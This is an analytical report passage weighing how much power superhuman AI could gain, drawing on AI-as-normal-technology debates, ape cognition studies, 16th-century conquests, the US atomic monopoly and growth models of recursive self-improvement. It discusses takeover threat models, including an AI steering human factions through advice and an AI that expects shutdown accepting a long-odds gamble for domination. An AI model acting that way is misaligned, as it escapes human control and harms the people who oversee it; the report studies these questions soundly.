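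Heylighen also argues that AI systems advanced so fast because they could absorb the written record of what billions of people had learned over millennia by observing and testing. Now that the systems have absorbed most of it, he expects further training on the same material to add less and less. An AI that rewrites its own code would still have this problem, because it learns nothing new about the outside world by working on itself. Genewein and colleagues report an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. They think AIs may be able to get round this by learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world, although today's systems can deteriorate when they train on AI-generated text.

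This is a good argument against an AI that becomes all-powerful by thinking in isolation, but it is weaker against an AI with laboratories. Heylighen says that the best way to get new data is for people to work together with AI, robots, satellites and measuring instruments, and that no AI could do it alone. But a large company or government already has the people and the instruments. Its AI would learn only as fast as its experiments allowed, but it would learn more by choosing better ones.

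Heylighen also argues that an AI devoted to a single goal could never gain general power as a step towards that goal. To eliminate all obstacles, it would have to list them, from termites and sunspots to every living person, then find a strategy for each and check how the strategies interact. There would be too many combinations for any computer to handle. No agent can remove every obstacle, but conquerors and monopolists became powerful by dealing with the few that mattered most. Heylighen explains that language models avoid having to consider every possibility by learning from experience what is relevant, and an AI could use the same skill to pick out its most important rivals. His separate claim that AIs have no drive to dominate is about their motives, not their abilities.

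### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, look for the limits mainly outside the AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be profound but to arrive over decades and stay under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor think "intelligence" is too vague a word for predicting what AI will do to the world, so they use "capability" and "power" instead. Capability is what a system can do. Power is the ability to change one's surroundings, which is close to "power to". Greater capability might give AI systems more power, and that power might lead people to lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they want to stop this from giving AI systems more power by restricting what the systems have access to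 and monitoring what they do. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence doubt that this can work, so they concentrate on alignment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply that control without alignment is possible, doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.

People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this power to knowledge and tools. AI is another tool, so when it improves, the people who use it become more capable. They think an AI should be compared with a trained team of people who have AI of their own.

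How far such a team would fall behind depends on the task. Narayanan, in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, sorts the limits on human performance into computational, intrinsic and knowledge limits. In chess, people are limited by how fast they can calculate, so a faster machine far outperforms them. In writing, the limit is in the task itself, so there may be little room to improve on the best humans. In medical research, the limit is knowledge that nobody has yet. Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess. On this basis, he and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

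Their argument about slow change divides the spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as coding assistants. Individuals begin to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and customs adapt. Narayanan describes what slows each stage. Researchers crowd into the same ideas, products have to become reliable as well as capable, users need time to learn, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories got the full benefit of electricity only after owners reorganised them around it. Self-driving cars took decades because developers had to put cars on the road, learn from what went wrong and try again. A review on the legal website Jotwell adds that buying more Nvidia chips cannot speed up such changes.

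The guide also distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but the effects depend on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. The part of a job that AI speeds up is also often one that earlier technology had already made fast, while the bottleneck is a regulation or an institution. US air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the harm from not upgrading it is obvious.

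Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded some points and extended others since the essay appeared. In the guide they explain that they said so little about self-improving AI because a better design can't remove bottlenecks outside the system. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement. In May 2026 they acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, mounting evidence that AI agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They see no conflict with their thesis, because it predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly.

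### Replies to the normal-technology view

The essay *AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that adoption may be slow but denies that this makes AI normal. Slow adoption is a fact about institutions, and a change that takes decades can still be unlike any before it. Earlier technologies gave people better ways to act on their own ideas, whereas AI can do the thinking too. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, similarly objects that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines replaced that too. These objections are partly about the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world.

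Like Yudkowsky, *AI is not normal technology* traces tools back to intelligence. It also objects that if "human plus AI" is the unit of comparison, every improvement in AI counts as a human gain by definition. Chess shows how this comparison can mislead. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, and argued for years that they beat the best computers playing alone. By about 2013, according to the essay, the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that chess is the exception because it rewards raw calculation. The essay offers protein structure prediction as a counterexample, since human accuracy levelled off at about 40% and AlphaFold reached about 90%. That is a fair reply to the claim that humans are near the limit of what is possible, but AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring,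 so it also illustrates the need for data.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, raised another objection to the prediction about forecasting. He argued that evolution never selected people for success in forecasting contests, so they are unlikely to have reached the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor quote him in the guide and reply that he has missed their point. They think trained forecasters with fairly simple software can already extract nearly all the information in the available data. They don't think biology fixes human ability, and they expect the same people to improve as the data and tools do.

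Unlike most of this debate, Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions, about forecasting and persuasion, can be tested. *AI is not normal technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which rates language models as better forecasters than the median member of the public but about 20% worse than the best humans, and projects that they will match the best by mid-2027. That would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they would be wrong if AI then became much better than human teams that use AI. On persuasion, the essay cites an experiment in which GPT-4 won most one-to-one debates against people when it could tailor its arguments to the listener. This is evidence that AI can be more persuasive than humans, but changing someone's opinion in a debate is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

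Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse. AI could help someone attack hospitals before it improves them. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he agrees with them about jobs but disagrees about risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. They expect a ban on dangerous models to fail because the core techniques are well known and rival states can catch up within months, so they propose strengthening society's defences in many places instead.

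### Limits that cap power, delay it or depend on people

Physical law, logic and the growth of errors in chaotic systems set permanent limits that make perfect foresight impossible. But these limits don't rule out a superintelligence becoming far more powerful than any human organisation. The limits on computing are vastly above the human level, and agents can often get around the limit on prediction by controlling events instead of forecasting them.

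The need for experiments, data, construction and new knowledge mostly causes delay, which matters more in some cases than in others. A cure that takes twenty years instead of two may come too late for current patients, though the delay makes little difference to medicine in the long run. Delay can also prevent a country from dominating its rivals. If its AI designs a superior weapon but the factories take three years to build, the rivals have three years to notice, copy the design or stop the project. Having a good idea first is therefore far from enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

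Laws, safety rules, the pace of adoption and the access that owners give their AI all depend on human choices. Competition can weaken these limits, since a firm that gives its AI more freedom may outdo a more careful one. *AI is not normal technology* gives the example of the Pentagon's request to use Anthropic's best model for all lawful purposes. An AI that was good at persuasion could also persuade the people who set these limits to loosen them, whereas it couldn't change a physical limit such as the speed of light. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge how much depends on these choices. They write in the guide that many of the limits on AI's power are external to the systems "and should be", and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction.

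## Evidence from other species, history and differences between people

The theoretical argument and the list of limits don't establish how much power an agent gains from extra intelligence. Some evidence comes from comparing humans with other animals, conquerors with the societies they conquered, and more able people with less able ones. But none of these comparisons includes a mind far more intelligent than a person, and intelligence is rarely the only difference.

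### People, chimpanzees and leopards

Chimpanzees are stronger than people and can outrun them, yet their survival now depends largely on what people decide. Clearer Thinking's *Why don't chimps run the world?* (2023) attributes human power to intelligence, learning and coordination, and asks whether people might one day be in the chimpanzees' position. Bostrom makes the same point with gorillas. The argument is persuasive because the biological difference looks small. Human brains are about three times the size of other great apes' brains, and the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about 6 million years ago. If a fairly modest change let one ape dominate the others, another modest change might have a similar effect.

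But human dominance is a single case. The forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* opens with a search for others that finds none. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than leopards, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees don't reshape the forest to suit themselves. If power rose steadily with intelligence, the most intelligent animal in each habitat should dominate the rest. The opening post suggests there may instead be a threshold that only humans have crossed. An AI might then need to cross a second threshold, above the human level, to gain the same sort of power over people, but nobody knows whether one exists.

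A commenter in the discussion points out that the more intelligent side can lose a contest. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but if neither swerves they both die. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel beats a rational opponent, who can see that swerving is the only way to survive. The trick takes little intelligence, and it works best against someone who reasons well. Biologists use a version of this game to explain why stags often give way to a rival without a fight. Suppose a stag gains 4 points by winning a mate and loses 10 from a serious injury. A population then settles at 40% aggressive animals and 60% that yield, because at that ratio both types do equally well. A more intelligent agent could still commit first or avoid such games, so they reduce the advantage of intelligence but don't remove it.

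Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) calls intelligence irrelevant in evolution, which rewards competence at surviving and reproducing. Viruses, for example, take over their hosts' cells without understanding the genetic code. This is a fair description of evolution, but survival is not the kind of power this report is about. A virus can do only what it evolved to do, whereas people decided to eradicate smallpox and succeeded.

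### What young children can do that apes can't

It also matters why humans became dominant, because an AI might lack whatever made the difference. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested two explanations. One is that humans have more general intelligence, including better memory, faster learning and the ability to plan further ahead. If so, a young child should beat an ape by a similar margin at every kind of task. The other, the "cultural intelligence hypothesis", is that humans evolved special skills for communicating with others and learning from them, and acquire most of their other abilities through these skills. If so, a child too young for school should beat an ape at social tasks but not at physical ones.

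The researchers gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care centre and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it changed places and using a stick to reach a reward. In the social learning tasks, an experimenter showed how to solve a simple but not obvious problem, and the participant then had to solve it.

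| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, though 74% of the chimpanzees got the reward with the stick, compared with 23% of the children. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape species.

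This is good evidence against the idea that human brains are better at everything from the start. The size of the social gap is less certain, because social learning accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between children and chimpanzees, and each participant had only three trials of it. Without the social-learning scale, the gap falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. Humans also designed and ran the tests, which might have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, apes did no better with other apes than with people. They also suggest that the special human skill might be understanding hidden causes in general, including what other people think and want, because the children did better than the apes at some causal tasks, such as working out from a noise where a reward was.

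Social skill alone doesn't bring power either. Domestic dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, and their lives depend on their owners. The study suggests that the important part of human intelligence was the ability to use what others already knew. This ability counts as intelligence on Legg and Hutter's definition, because an agent that learns well from others can achieve its goals in more environments.

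### Knowledge that builds up over generations

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* compares two imaginary people. Alice is a genius, but she lives in the Stone Age, and fetching water can take her a whole day. Bob has average ability but lives in the United States today, so he can order drinks from other continents. Much of Bob's power comes from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between her time and his, rather than from his own. He also benefits from many more people working together through banks, markets and the internet.

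The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends a similar explanation in *The Secret of Our Success*. According to a reader's summary in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, Henrich argues that chimpanzees match or beat people on some measures of mental ability, such as working memory, but can't build up knowledge over many lifetimes. In humans, knowledge and biology reinforced each other. Cooking, for example, allowed smaller stomachs and bigger brains, and people with bigger brains could learn more from others. Henrich also describes isolated groups that became too small to retain complex skills such as boat-building.

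A larger group is less likely to lose a skill, even if its members are no more intelligent than those of a smaller group. If each child has a one in ten chance of fully mastering boat building, a group with 20 children per generation has a 12% chance that no child in a given generation masters it, and about a 73% chance of losing the skill within ten generations. For a group with 200 children per generation, the chance of losing it over the same period is negligible.

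In *Better without AI*, quoted in the same discussion, David Chapman objects that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the huge gains since the Industrial Revolution almost certainly didn't come from greater innate intelligence. The second point is much stronger. Long before farming, people had fire and cooked food, and they had spread from Africa to Australia and the Americas, which no other ape has done. But by a commenter's rough dates, *Homo sapiens* arose 200,000 years ago and farming began 12,000 years ago, so the species spent about 94% of its existence without farms, cities or writing. Most of the growth in human power came later, while brains stayed much the same.

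If that is right, human-level intelligence achieves little on its own. AI Impacts describes what it produces as "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". The obvious reply is that AI would start with the knowledge humans have accumulated. Language models have already absorbed far more text than anyone could read. Developers can also copy whatever a system has learned, so a group of AIs wouldn't lose skills the way a human group can when its boat-builders die. *AGI safety from first principles* includes copying, cooperation and cultural learning among AIs in its route to superintelligence.

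AIs could therefore probably accumulate knowledge faster than people, but it isn't clear how much power this would bring. The forum writer thinks that whether a society accumulates knowledge at all may make more difference than how fast it does so. A society that builds on its discoveries can eventually reach most of what a faster one reaches. Even so, a century's lead would matter a great deal in a conflict between the two. A country with 1920s weapons, for example, would be at a great disadvantage against a modern army.

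An AI system also needs something to learn from. One commenter doubts that a language model trained in 1950 would have been much use, even with modern hardware, because there was no internet to train it on. Some of a society's knowledge isn't written down. People pick it up by watching others, or buy it in the form of a factory whose design reflects what its builders knew. AI systems could get this knowledge too, but only if people gave them similar opportunities.

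AI Impacts also doubts how much one very clever system could do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI twice as clever as any person would usually sell its work and buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else has, rather than get technology twice as good. If its owners kept the money, it might not get even that larger share. An exception is a problem that only the very best minds can solve. If nobody can prove a certain theorem, an AI slightly better than the best mathematician could beat all of humanity at that one task.

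The argument works well against a single AI system but much less well against a large population of them. In the earlier calculation, the hardware used for one training run could support from 17,000 to hundreds of millions of AI workers. At the upper end, they would form a society of their own if they were as capable as people and could work together.

### Three conquests

History contains many cases of a small group gaining power over a large society. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, examined three from the early 16th century in a post for AI Impacts. He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if its technology and strategy are only somewhat better than its opponents'. He therefore thinks an AI takeover is less implausible than people sometimes assume. He says that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

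Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, though Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a history textbook, gives 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannons. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. The city rose against the Spaniards and they fled with heavy losses, but in 1521 they returned with a huge allied army and captured the city.

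Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, agreed to meet him and felt safe because he had some 40,000 men nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. The Spaniards ambushed him, collected an enormous ransom in gold and then executed him.

Afonso de Albuquerque fought for Portugal in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. He aimed to control trade by seizing important ports, and by 1513 he had largely succeeded.

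| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Guns, steel armour and horses, all new to the Aztecs | Much the same advantage over the Incas | Better ships, armour and cannons, but some opponents had more guns |
| Disease | Smallpox struck after the first fighting in the capital | An epidemic came before him | No important part |
| Local support | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final assault | Inca generals and puppet rulers | Allies who were crucial to his success |
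| Experience | The earlier Spanish conquest of the Canary Islands | The example of Cortés | A century of Portuguese raids and fort-building around Africa |

Technology was clearly important, but Kokotajlo doubts that it was enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left, they probably would not have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than he did. This seems plausible, although nobody can test it. Afonso's campaigns are better evidence, because he won against armies that also had gunpowder.

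The role of disease is more controversial. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argues that epidemics had made native societies easy to conquer. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says that smallpox helped Cortés take the capital as much as military strength and strategy did. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox arrived after Cortés had already held the emperor hostage and fled the city, that it also killed his allies, and that the defenders still fought hard in the final battle.

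How far disease weakens his argument depends on how much an epidemic damages an empire beyond the deaths it causes. The deaths alone would hardly reduce the achievement, because if an epidemic killed nine in ten people in an empire of 10 million, the survivors would still outnumber 168 soldiers by about 6,000 to one. But an epidemic can also kill commanders, stop the harvest and start a war over the succession, so an empire that loses 90% of its people may lose far more than 90% of its strength. In Africa, by comparison, tropical diseases killed Europeans in large numbers, and Europeans conquered little of the interior before the late 19th century, despite their better weapons.

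Local allies supplied most of Cortés's fighting strength. He had about 1,000 Spaniards in the final assault, around 1% of his side or less. It is therefore more accurate to say that the Spaniards took over the leadership of a rebellion and later betrayed the rebels than that a few hundred men defeated an empire of millions. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Kokotajlo accepts the point about allies but argues that an AI could have human allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and be in charge by the end. This is a better analogy for an AI takeover than a war between robots and people, though it requires people to follow the AI's advice without noticing where it leads.

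Kokotajlo guesses that the missing factor was skill at strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The conquerors knew when they could break their word, whom to recruit and how much a hostage was worth. Their opponents had never met such people and often misjudged them.

If he is right, the conquests are not direct evidence about intelligence. We have no reason to think that Spaniards were innately more intelligent than Aztecs or Incas. They had different tools, more relevant experience, resistance to certain diseases and a lot of luck. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might give an AI the same benefits as experience, but he has to assume this because the conquests don't test it. The conquests do show that numbers of soldiers and amounts of wealth are a poor guide to who will win, and that a small group can direct a much larger number of people.

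His choice of cases also favours success. He argues that three such conquests from one small region in one period can't be a coincidence, and that there were few comparable failures. But the three weren't independent, since Pizarro could copy Cortés. Resistance also continued after victory in the capital. One Inca puppet ruler rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and the Spaniards didn't fully control the former empire until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

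### The American atomic monopoly

A much larger lead in weapons did not give one country control of the world. The United States used two atomic bombs against Japan in August 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The United States also had the world's largest economy during those four years, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the Communists won most of the civil war in China.

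This could mean that the lead wasn't decisive, or that it was and the Americans chose not to use it. Readers of *Superintelligence 7* disagree. One thinks that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replies that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Without long-range missiles, the United States would have had to get bombers past a strong Soviet air force, and Soviet troops might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

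The second view seems more likely to be right about the first year or two, when the Americans had only a handful of bombs. It is less clear for 1948 or 1949, when they had many more. Nobody can settle what would have happened, but the case shows that a weapon gives its owner less power than its destructive force suggests if the owner has too few of them or cannot deliver them reliably.

The American government also had reasons to hold back. Most of its citizens wanted peace, and an unprovoked attack on Soviet cities would have killed enormous numbers of people. Another reader points out that a government might refuse a gamble with even odds of world domination or its own destruction, while an AI might accept it. If domination is worth 1 and destruction 0, a government that values its present situation at 0.8 should gamble only if its chance of success is above 80%. An AI that expects its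 developer to switch it off soon might value its present situation at 0.05, so a 6% chance would be enough. American restraint is therefore weak evidence about what an AI with alien goals would do. It is better evidence about democratic governments that direct an AI, since they would have similar reasons for caution.

Grace adds that a country's lead isn't the same as a lead held by a small group within it. Even if the United States could have dominated the world, the scientists who built the bomb could not have, because they depended on the government for factories and materials and on the air force to deliver the weapon. The lead was also hard to keep. The first explosion showed every government that such a weapon was possible, and Soviet spies obtained details of the bomb's design.

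### Ability, careers and wealth

Comparing people within one country comes closest to separating the effects of intelligence from those of technology and culture, because people in the same country share most of their technology and culture. AI Impacts argues that these comparisons give little support to the idea that intelligence brings power. The most powerful people aren't generally the most intelligent, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, doesn't have major influence in the world. Someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, apparently earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone with an average IQ.

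Large studies find that people with higher cognitive ability do moderately better at work. Sackett and colleagues (2022) re-examined decades of research on how well hiring tests predict job performance in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Employers mostly see the performance of people they have hired, who differ less in ability than applicants as a whole. This lowers the measured correlations, so earlier researchers had adjusted them upwards. Sackett and colleagues argue that many of these adjustments were too large. They estimate the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at about 0.31, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.51.

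*Do You Have to Be Smart to Be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) used a survey that followed thousands of Americans born between 1957 and 1964. Those with higher test scores earned more, but after accounting for other differences between people, Zagorsky found no clear relationship between scores and wealth. High earners can spend a lot, and some people inherit money.

Two Swedish studies used the tests that young men took when they enlisted for military service to compare future leaders with nearly all men of their age. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, had data on more than a million men and found that the typical chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. He was in the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, personal qualities such as emotional stability, and height. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*,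 found that Swedish politicians were on average more intelligent and better suited to leadership than the people they represented, even compared with others from the same family background. AI Impacts describes the difference between elected representatives and the public as a slight shift in the distribution.

If cognitive ability has a correlation of 0.3 with some measure of success, it accounts for only 9% of the variation in success (0.3 squared). The other 91% is associated with other factors, such as personality, family, health and luck. Of two people picked at random, the more able one will be more successful only about 60% of the time, if both measures follow the usual bell curve.

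The same correlation matters more at the extremes. A person whose ability is two standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of 130, has only about a 3.5% chance of reaching the top 1% in success, but that is nearly five times the chance for a person of average ability, which is about 0.7%. Ability may not cause all of this difference, because some of the correlation may arise from well-off parents helping their children do better both on tests and in their careers.

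None of this tells us how much a far more intelligent mind would achieve, because a correlation depends on how widely people differ. If each unit of ability adds $b$ to success, ability has a spread of $s$ and everything else contributes a spread of $e$, then

$$r = \frac{b\,s}{\sqrt{b^2 s^2 + e^2}}$$

For $b = 0.3$, $s = 1$ and $e = 0.954$, the correlation is 0.3. If ability varied ten times as widely and everything else stayed the same, the correlation would rise to 0.95, and ability would account for 91% of the variation instead of 9%, even though each unit of ability would have the same effect as before. In reality, the effect of each unit could shrink as other bottlenecks begin to limit results, or grow once a mind can solve problems that no person can.

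AI Impacts disputes the claim that people are too similar in ability for the human range to be informative. In chess, the strongest and weakest players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, which means the weaker player could expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. The gap between amateurs and a program that moves at random is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range isn't tiny compared with the range below it. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997.

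Chess ratings also reflect years of practice, so people differ much more in chess skill than in general intelligence. But the comparison still shows that the advantage of greater ability depends heavily on the task. Both chess players start with the same pieces, and neither can use inherited wealth or hire a better player during the game. Outside chess, money, allies, reputation and legal rights all help people gain power, and an AI acting for itself might have none of them. On the other hand, the studies of work and wealth include nobody who thinks a hundred times faster than a colleague or works as ten thousand identical copies, as an AI might.

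## Economic models of what superhuman AI could produce

Economists use models to estimate what a large population of AI workers could do. They relate the amount of research people have done to the progress that followed, then calculate what would happen if a much larger number of machines did the research instead.

### How research becomes progress

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

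$$\dot{A} = q\,R^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

$A$ is the stock of ideas, or how good technology is, and $\dot{A}$ is how much it improves in a year. $R$ is research effort and $q$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures crowding. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress made in a year. If it is below 1, progress less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\phi$ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If it is below 1, a constant number of researchers achieves smaller and smaller percentage improvements, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first.

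*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets $\lambda$ to 1 and $\phi$ to −2 for the economy as a whole. With those values, research effort has to grow eightfold each time technology becomes twice as good to keep the percentage rate of improvement the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that human research effort grows about 4% a year, which would support technological progress of about 1.3% a year.

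### What changes when AI does the research

Human research effort grows slowly, but the number of AIs doing research can grow much faster because it rises with the supply of computers and the efficiency of the software, which research itself improves.

Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software while the hardware stays the same, and let $A$ be the efficiency of the software. When $A$ doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ doubles too. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda+\phi-1}$, and it rises over time only if $\lambda+\phi$ is greater than 1. If $\phi$ is below 1, this is the same as the condition

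$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} > 1$$

Here $r$ is the number of times capability eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. Growth accelerates only if $r > 1$. With $\lambda = 1$, the time between doublings changes as follows.

| $r$ | Time for each doubling, compared with the previous one | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | Growth accelerates |
| 1 | The same | Steady exponential growth |
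| 1/2 | Twice as long | Growth slows |
| 1/3 (the economy-wide value) | Four times as long | Growth slows sharply |

If $r$ stayed at 2 and the first doubling took a year, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in less than three and a half years. This is hyperbolic growth, and the "singularity" is the point at which it becomes infinite. No real system can reach that point, so the practical question is how far growth would go before $r$ fell below 1.

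The condition is different from full automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help. A company could reach that stage and still see progress slow down if $r$ were too low. Rapid progress doesn't prove that the feedback loop is strong either, because it can have other causes, such as a large increase in spending. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which expresses the condition as a reproduction number like that of an epidemic, explains that a loop can start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration.

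### Estimates of the feedback

MacAskill and Moorhouse think evidence from several kinds of software shows that doubling research effort generally more than doubles performance or efficiency. They estimate a roughly even chance that AI research on software would drive accelerating progress.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tested the condition with recent data. It holds if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is $r$, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold each year. The second is the effect of better algorithms on capability, which they estimate at about 6.5 using an exponential version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third is how much research effort rises with each extra point on the index. They have almost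 no direct evidence for this number, but it would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the productivity gain at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out at 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger.

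This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The published estimates they list range from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times a year, for everything that goes into a modern system. If the true rate were 2.5 times a year and the other inputs stayed the same, the threshold would rise from 15% to about 18% per point. At 10 times a year, it would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. In *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note about the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

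Cunningham and colleagues also have to assume that AI research effort improves algorithms the way human effort has, because nearly all the data come from years when people did the research. The assumption could be wrong in either direction. A million copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than a million different people would, which would lower $\lambda$. Or they might share their results so well that they duplicate less.

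### Why an acceleration might not last

AI may improve some parts of AI development much faster than others. If two necessary processes each account for half of the computing cost and AI improves only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A shortage of good data, or limits on how many experiments developers' computers can run at once, could also hold research back. AI might also become much better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without becoming much better at most paid work.

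Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, because developers who put more agents and computers on a problem get more repetition and waste. This would put $\lambda$ well below 1 in the equation.

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the singularity hypothesis, which predicts an intelligence explosion like the one Good described. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

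The equation already accounts for the first objection, since growth can accelerate even as ideas become harder to find if the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate. The objection about linear gains is correct for the Epoch index, which rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. But if each point makes research a fixed percentage more productive, research productivity grows exponentially as the score rises linearly. The outcome depends on the size of that percentage, which is the number Cunningham and colleagues have the least evidence for. The objection about slow steps is harder to answer, and Jones has built a model of the whole economy around it.

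### Weak links

Suppose a process takes 100 days. If AI does 90 days of the work instantly and doesn't change the other 10, the process runs ten times faster, and no further improvement in the AI can speed it up. If AI instead does those 90 days of work ten times faster, that part takes 9 days and the whole process takes 19, so it runs about 5.3 times faster.

Jones and Tonetti apply the same idea to an economy made up of many tasks:

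$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$Y$ is total output, $Y_i$ is the output of one task, and $\sigma$ (the elasticity of substitution) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit the total. The 100-day process corresponds to $\sigma = 0.5$. If tasks that account for a share $s$ of GDP became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

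$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

| $\sigma$ | Gain in GDP from infinite software (2% of GDP) | Gain in GDP from infinite cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, at which infinite cognitive work would raise GDP by just under a fifth. But this calculation leaves the replaced workers idle. If they moved to the tasks that AI couldn't do, output would rise further.

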